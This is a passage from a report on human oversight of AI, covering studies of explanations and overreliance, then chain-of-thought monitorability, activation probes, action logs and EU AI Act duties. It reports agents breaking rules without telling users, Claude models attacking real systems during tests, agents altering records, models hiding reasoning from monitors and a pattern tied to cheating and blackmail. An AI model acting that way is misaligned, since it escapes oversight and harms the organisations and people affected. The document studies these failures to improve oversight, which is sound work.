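*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 clinicians who, unlike online workers judging beer reviews, had professional knowledge to check the AI's advice against. They were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

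Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions either alone or with explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table shows their accuracy with it.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
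|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by about 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

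The explanations did contain clues to the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is harder to interpret than the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example, because it does not show which feature the model used there or why it mattered. Clinicians also had only three cases from the biased model in which to notice a pattern. A safety team reviewing hundreds of such images together might have recognised the problem, but the experiment did not test this.

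A smaller study also found that explanations gave specialists little benefit. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Because the heat map always came last, practice could account for some of that small gain. The review rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

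Some medical studies report clear gains from explanations. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuades people to agree with correct advice will improve their accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

### Learning from the right answers

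In most of these experiments, people never found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that this explains many of the poor results. They checked the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included any outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after each decision. In the typical study, people completed about 30 trials in a single session without practice.

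Berger and colleagues again compared the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so this could be chance. In studies without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

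Explanations and feedback could plausibly work together. A loan officer who regularly learns how his cases turned out might find that the model is often wrong when a self-employed applicant's chart shows a long bar for income. He can then treat that combination as a warning. Without feedback, the same bar only makes the score look well founded.

The evidence for this is still weak. The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have used tasks that people are better at. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding other features of the studies to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. But they describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

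Good results in a study that gives people both explanations and feedback do not show that the explanations helped. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants who judged reviews learned after each one whether they had been right. Together with the AI, they outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but they did equally well without explanations.

If feedback does turn out to be what was missing, some overseers will get it much more easily than others. A radiologist may learn within days from a second scan or an operation whether a patient was bleeding. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and he never learns whether the applicants he refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning difficult. Lenders could partly remedy this by mixing in old cases with known outcomes and showing officers those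 outcomes immediately after they decide.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that this is why so many explanations fail. In their view, it matters little to someone deciding a single case whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

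In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI states that a maze has a route to the exit, and a person has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the AI draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If the drawn route does cross a wall, however, that may not be enough to show that the AI's claim is wrong, since another route could exist.

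A quotation from a trusted source can also let a person verify an AI system's answer to a factual question. But a list of the features that raised a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending does not let a judge verify the prediction, because nobody can yet know whether it is true. She will probably feel reassured if the list matches her intuition, and she may explain away the difference if it does not.

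Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this improvement, and in those three, people did equally well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they were explaining results that were already known, so experiments that vary the difficulty of checking are a better test of the theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

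*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with a total of 731 participants. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw the AI's route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

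In the first experiment, seeing the AI's route made no notable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that people weigh the effort of solving the maze themselves, checking the AI's route or simply accepting its answer. Checking takes almost as much effort as solving in a small maze, but much less in a large one, where it becomes worthwhile.

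The other experiments support this account. People relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money, and when the explanation was easier to check, for instance a highlighted line instead of written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance seems to depend partly on how much effort checking takes and what an overseer gains by it, both of which an organisation can influence.

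The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which most explanations in credit or medicine do not guarantee.

An explanation can still make part of a decision checkable. The loan officer cannot verify that an applicant will default, but a chart that ranks debt first shows him which figure to compare with her statements, and a link from the debt bar to those statements would make the comparison quicker. The chart helps because it directs him to evidence outside the model, as an outline around a suspected bleed does for a radiologist. Explanations help less with errors that leave no such evidence.

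### Making people think first

Designers can also try to stop people accepting advice too quickly. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, required participants to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

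When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice right away accepted its choice 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI still did better in these cases, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with the simple ones (57% and 56%). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people reject some correct advice, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses the interface its staff prefer may therefore let more errors through. Forcing designs make most sense where missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct output.

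Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive display that explained only the AI's recommendation when the AI was confident, and also highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer when it was not. People agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have known when to be suspicious without knowing the correct answer. The display also could not help with errors the AI made with high confidence.

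Mishra and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their car experiment. They suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict rather than arguing for each verdict. They have not yet tested these suggestions.

### Explaining where the AI is weak

All these displays help, at best, with the case on the screen. An overseer could also learn in advance which kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong. A radiologist who knows that her tool mistakes calcified tissue for blood can look for calcification whenever it raises an alert, without needing to understand how the network works. Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a dynamic control task. Berger and colleagues cite this work in arguing that guidance is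 particularly useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. A single experimental task is weak evidence about hospitals or banks, but unlike most attributions, this approach gives overseers a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

People may also misjudge their own abilities. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments and could hand any prediction over to an AI. Half saw charts of how the AI generally used features such as living space and year of construction. On average, agents without the charts expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but managed only 11%. Agents with the charts expected 44% and managed 14%. Their predictions were not significantly better, but they were less overconfident, handed over more cases and chose those cases better. A second experiment, in which 200 finance and insurance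 professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, produced similar results.

The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from a participant's own. Participants decided whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's prediction, so the experiments do not show that explanations help people catch errors. They do suggest that explanations can reduce the other mistake in the opening example, where an overseer overrides a correct output because she overestimates her own judgement.

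Organisations can also decide beforehand which parts of a task the AI does and which a person does. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had tried this. People and AI together did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the difference was far from statistically significant.

### From short sessions to months of work

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Participants had usually never seen the system before and would never use it again. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the median participant finished in 17 minutes, and the estate agents took about 12. A loan officer who has used a model for three years knows far more about it than these participants knew about theirs, but may also have developed habits such as confirming every refusal within 40 seconds.

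Some differences between experiments and real work suggest that experiments underestimate how well overseers catch mistakes. Participants mostly see the same information as the AI, and often less than they would have at work. A loan officer can check the applicant's bank statements or call her, and a radiologist can compare earlier scans or examine the patient. Participants also have little to lose from a mistake. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, so professional responsibility might reduce it too.

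Other differences, however, may make people better at catching mistakes in these experiments than at work. The simulated AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes and 25% of the meals, and half of the AI predictions that clinicians saw came from a biased model. Errors at work may be much rarer, and people who rarely find one may stop looking. Participants in an experiment also know that someone is studying their decisions, and they have no other work waiting. These studies do not show which set of differences matters more.

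Professional experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. The clinicians misled by the biased model were qualified, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants. But medical expertise differs from experience with a particular model, and none of the experiments described here trained people to oversee a system and then followed them through months of ordinary work.

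The experiments also focus on people who decide one case at a time. Fok and Weld limit their argument to such decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will work on new data. The weak results for real-time overseers do not show that explanations are useless to safety teams or developers, because few of these experiments examine their work.

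Field evidence is scarce. The review of medical imaging mentions prospective deployments among its better studies, but the results it reports most clearly come from experiments such as the one with neurosurgeons. No published trial appears to have given explanations to a random half of trained overseers and counted the real errors each half caught over several months.

The work such a trial requires may be one reason. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations raise the share of errors that radiologists catch from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each group would need about 7,000 scans, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each one. The true number would be higher, because each radiologist reads many scans and her results are not independent. Planting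 errors would reduce the number of scans needed, but the hospital would have to prevent those errors from affecting real patients. To test Berger and colleagues' idea as well, it would need four groups of radiologists, who would receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

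## What can be explained and reviewed in language models and AI agents?

Suppose the lender now gives the routine work to an AI agent that runs on a large language model. The agent reads an applicant's documents, requests her record from the credit bureau, writes to her about anything missing and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. If the draft recommends a refusal, the officer still wants to know why. But the agent works through many steps instead of turning a few inputs into one score, and the mistake he needs to find may be in the third step of thirty.

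### Why scores for each input do not carry over

For the lender's old model, an attribution divided 24 points between income and debt. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the whole input and everything the model has written so far. If the applicant's file has 2,000 tokens and the recommendation has 500, a full attribution of the recommendation to the file contains a million scores. Software can group tokens into sentences or documents to produce fewer scores, but the scores then depend on the grouping.

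It is also harder to say what the scores should add up to. The credit model produced a risk, but the obvious number to use for a language model is the probability of the exact text it wrote. "We cannot offer you a loan" and "Your application was unsuccessful" express the same decision, so a phrase in the file could get a high score only because it affected the wording. Deleting words can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" is removed from "She has not missed a payment".

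For an agent, an attribution would also have to account for the agent's actions. The bureau replied at step five only because the agent sent a request at step two. If the software removed one line of the application, the agent might send a different request and get a different reply, and every later step could change. To measure the effect of that line, the lender would have to rerun the agent in a copy of its systems with simulated replies. It would need many runs because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

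Some failures become clear only when many outputs are reviewed together. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. One discount could look like ordinary salesmanship, and the loss was clear only across many transactions.

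### Five kinds of evidence, and who can see them

Instead of attributions, overseers have a model's stated reasons, its chain of thought, the sources it cites, measurements of its internal activity and logs of its actions. The table shows typical access to these when a lender uses a model through the provider's online service.

| Evidence | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Yes, if it keeps the conversations | Yes | Yes |
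| Chain of thought | In full | Often only a summary | A summary or nothing |
| Cited sources | Only those that pass through its service | Yes | Those the user is able to open |
| Internal activity | Yes | No | No |
| Action logs | Requests to the model and its replies | Actions in the deployer's own systems | Whatever the deployer discloses |

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can see all five, though it may lack the skills to measure internal activity. With a hosted model, the provider decides what the lender can see. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that one of the company's tools now showed summaries instead of the full chain of thought. The developer had used the full text to find and correct the model's misreadings of a request.

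Outside evaluators face similar restrictions. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measured how often monitors fail to notice an agent completing a hidden side task. A monitor is software, often another language model, that reviews an agent's work and raises alarms. When METR tested GPT-5, it could see the model's reasoning but, at OpenAI's request, used only OpenAI's models to monitor those transcripts.

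Often one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between these organisations. The lender may know that its agent sent a letter to the wrong person but have no access to the reasoning that preceded it, while the model's provider has the reasoning but doesn't know who should have received the letter.

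### Stated reasons and operative reasons

If the officer asks the agent why it recommended a refusal, the model writes its reply by the same process that produced the recommendation, without consulting a record of its earlier computation. The reply may be accurate, but a plausible reason for refusing a loan is easy to write whatever actually led to the recommendation. The officer who recalls his reasons a year later may likewise give a plausible account that is wrong.

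A chain of thought has a better claim to be an explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer depends partly on it. For a hard problem, the model may need the written steps much as a person needs paper for long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called chains of thought a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety, since people could check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expected some misbehaviour to go unnoticed.

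A model's written reasoning can still leave out what determined its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments defended a wrong answer, and the study attributes the pattern to hidden biases that the arguments rationalised. Models also corrected errors without mentioning it and used plainly illogical shortcuts on difficult mathematics problems.

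An answer may also omit something that the chain of thought contains. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency-conversion agent from a Google tutorial. Its instructions prohibited it from doing arithmetic itself and told it to stop and alert the user if a tool seemed faulty. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent's reasoning mentioned the relevant rule and a way to comply with it, but the agent broke the rule and did not tell the user. Access to the chain of thought matters here because a user who saw only the answer had no sign of the breach. This is a single demonstration, so it does not show how often such breaches happen.

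One way to test a stated reason is to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. To test whether this false information explained the models' behaviour, Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. The false information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems in these incidents and a similar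 one at a British institute.

Cited sources avoid part of this difficulty because the overseer doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. If the draft says that the applicant owes £18,000 and links to the page of the bureau's report with that figure, the officer can open the page and see whose loans it lists. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of checking. The link does not prove that the model relied on the page, and a draft with accurate citations can still omit a document that supports a different conclusion. The officer has to look elsewhere for such documents.

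### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make it mention fewer shortcuts without an equal drop in the number it takes. Someone who judges the model by its written reasoning alone may then see an improvement that has not happened. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. A deployer could cause the same problem by fine-tuning a model to make its reasoning sound more compliant.

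Other kinds of training may make the reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) presents a method that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The measure is mutual information, which is high when knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for satisfying one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning other training had made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. These results come from research models, and it is not yet known whether the method works as well on the largest commercial systems.

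### How long will visible reasoning stay informative?

Visible reasoning is useful to overseers because models have needed to write out their steps on hard tasks and have had little control over what they write. Both conditions weakened during 2026.

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. By September, OpenAI was reporting that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less about misbehaviour. According to The Stack, OpenAI stated in the model's documentation that its chains of thought were often shorter and left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the 2025 paper who was then on OpenAI's technical staff, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

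The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which someone can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

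*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

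*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides similar evidence. It estimates how long a task can be, measured in human working time, for the model to succeed half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on a wider range of tasks than mathematics. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the model did so well on the team's tasks, but even the bottom of its widest range, eight minutes, is ahead of the forecast.

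Wang and colleagues looked for causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

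Here *n* is the number of tokens in a text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Some changes in model architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written text.

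Developers lower perplexity deliberately because a model that predicts text better is usually more capable. The loss of visible reasoning is therefore partly a side effect of ordinary progress, so developers can't prevent it just by avoiding training mistakes like Google's. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It rightly calls its two measures imperfect, because a model may write out its steps even when it could solve the problem without doing so. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models, as OpenAI has done.

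If a model's chain of thought describes a breach of the rules, an overseer still has good reason to investigate. The absence of such a description was never proof that nothing went wrong, and it is becoming weaker evidence with each generation of models.

### What internal activity can add

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to each token. Researchers can train a probe to recognise a pattern in them. They collect examples with and without some property, such as dishonest answers and honest ones, record the activations and fit a simple classifier:

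$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those in the dishonest examples. Because the probe uses activations rather than the text, it can in principle flag a run whose written reasoning shows no sign of dishonesty.

Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern they labelled "desperation" in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger when the model was under pressure in controlled tests, and it made cheating and blackmail more likely. The label is the researchers' interpretation, but they could test the pattern's link to behaviour.

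For systems already in use, such methods mainly give the provider an additional source of evidence. The provider can search for worrying patterns before release and run probes that raise alerts afterwards. OpenAI says that monitors can examine actions or activations, but that it has so far also relied on the chain of thought. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

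Somebody also has to follow up on an alarm. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches nine harmful runs and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. The reviewer needs the transcript and the action log to tell them apart, because a high score doesn't show what the agent did. A loan officer gets even less help from a probe, since he usually can't see the score. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many more real errors overseers catch with such alarms.

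### When a log can support a finding

Deployers control logs more directly than any other evidence. The lender can record every file its agent opened and every message it sent, regardless of what the model wrote about them. But a complete list of actions may not give a reviewer the answer they need.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events. A log is sufficient to answer such a question only if some procedure could derive the right answer from its contents. It is insufficient if the same log could result both from a situation where the answer is yes and from one where it is no. Janssen argues that the log must therefore classify events in the categories the law uses, such as "protected data", and record the relation the question is about, such as whether one message drew on a particular file. The table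 applies his four examples to the lender.

| Question | What a plain log shows | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the lender's systems? | The agent sent a file at 14:02 and had permission to send it | The type of data in the file, and whether the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The agent carried out the action | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
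| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message contained information from the file |
| Was the agent's authority valid? | The agent used a permission | What the permission covered, and whether it was still in force at that moment |

The information barrier is the hardest of these. In Janssen's scenario, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to write to traders at the same firm. A breach occurs if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log that lists the two actions separately looks the same whether or not this happened, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help.

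Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient, since a log can have both and still be false or incomplete. A log also misses information that moves unrecorded, for instance when a person copies something from one screen to another or a summary omits the source of a fact. The criterion does not cover questions about patterns, such as whether the lender discriminates. Janssen supports it by logical argument and has not yet reported results from his planned experiment, in which panels of experts would answer the same questions from three kinds of log. If experts with plain logs did as well as those with the fuller ones, he would accept that the criterion is false or trivial.

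Unlike the credit model, an agent may be able to write to the records that reviewers rely on. Anthropic has published case studies in which misbehaving agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that in the real incidents of 2026, by contrast, agents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. He recommends treating an agent's own output as untrusted and protecting the systems that record it as critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the lender's agent should not be able to edit the log.

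### Two reviews after the fact

Problems recorded in even a sound log go unnoticed until somebody searches it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the impact minimal.

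Anthropic's earlier investigation of the security tests shows how a developer with full records can miss something. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and the agent found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across more transcripts with internet access that Anthropic had not included in the search, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result of such a search depends on which transcripts the developer includes and, because software has to do most of the reading at this scale, on how well the reviewing model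 recognises a problem.

Outsiders can check a company's review only against what the company discloses. In its October report, Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions leave a reader unable to judge whether the impact really was minimal. An independent reviewer with access to the transcripts could judge this better. Anthropic planned such a review of the security tests with METR, and the missed transcripts were found during the preparations.

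### Setting limits before the agent acts

These reviews came after the actions, and faster monitoring only partly solves that problem. Rein links to a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers should do more of their work in advance. Its example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, answers routine ones and arranges meetings, processing dozens of items an hour. If the professor approves every message, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she only reviews monthly patterns, a confidential result may already have reached a journalist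 by the time she looks.

Before the agent starts, the human overseer writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. The agent then works within these limits. She still oversees the agent while it works, but the agenda determines when she needs to. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda.

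The agenda has to state things that a human assistant would learn from colleagues. A friendly, prompt and accurate reply to the journalist satisfies every immediate reason for answering an email, yet it can breach the group's commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he understands why confidentiality matters. Baum and colleagues doubt that a conversation with an agent can reliably establish this, so they want the commitment stated in a form that the agent can follow and the professor can later check.

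They identify four ways this can fail. The professor may specify the wrong limits, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss what happened. In their view, she is answerable for the results even when she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. That seems harsh if the provider's model ignored a clear instruction, and they discuss the objections that the scheme leaves her answerable for bad luck and may give her an illusion of control. The proposal is a philosophical account that has not been tested in a trial. It also relies on inspection, so it shares the weaknesses of stated justifications and incomplete logs.

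A limit that is only an instruction to the model differs in practice from a barrier in the surrounding software. In one of UK AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of its test design.

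The lender could likewise withhold the agent's permission to send refusals, so that every refusal it drafts has to go through an officer. This barrier would work even if the agent's reasoning were misleading, because it does not depend on anyone reading that reasoning. But the officer would still have to find out whether the £18,000 is the applicant's debt.

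## What do laws and financial supervisors require?

The lender voluntarily chose to have an officer review every refusal its agent proposes. If it does business in the EU, the law will soon require some form of human oversight, because the AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Data protection law, American credit law and financial supervisors' rules also require firms to give reasons and keep records. These rules variously serve the overseer, the refused applicant and the bank's depositors, so a firm can satisfy one and still break another.

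### Who owes what under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The lender's model comes under Annex III, and the hospital's CT tool would normally come under Annex I as a medical device.

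Article 16, reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for meeting the Act's technical requirements, including logging, information for deployers and human oversight. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
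| 12 | Provider | Deployers and authorities | A system that can record events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and oversight |
| 14 | Provider | Overseers | A design that people can oversee effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Authorities | Storage of the logs it controls, for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers, affected people, the provider and authorities | Competent overseers, monitoring, stored logs, and notice that the system is in use |
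| 86 | Deployer | Affected people | An explanation of the system's role in a decision |

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people recognise risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list includes who verified a match. A credit model's log could probably meet the standard without the chart the officer saw or his reason for confirming the refusal, although the complaints handler needed both.

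Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the known circumstances in which the system may cause harm. Where relevant, they must also state how well it works for particular groups and describe any explanation tools it has. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a particular method, such as SHAP. The list of limitations may be more useful to many overseers. For example, a radiologist could learn from it that the tool mistakes calcified tissue for blood.

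The European Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
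- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt

The first and third items concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. The second requires awareness of a bias, which does not ensure that people resist it. As an extra safeguard for biometric identification, a deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

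The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time. A lender whose officers have 40 seconds to review each file could argue that it has met every requirement, and a regulator would have to answer that "support" includes enough time for the review.

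The deployer must also monitor the system. If its use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already set by financial services law.

The deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty would not oblige anyone to check whether the £18,000 belonged to this applicant. Data protection law covers that mistake, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected.

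Deployers must store the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum would have been too short for the applicant who complained after a year. Banks must store the logs with the records they keep under financial services law.

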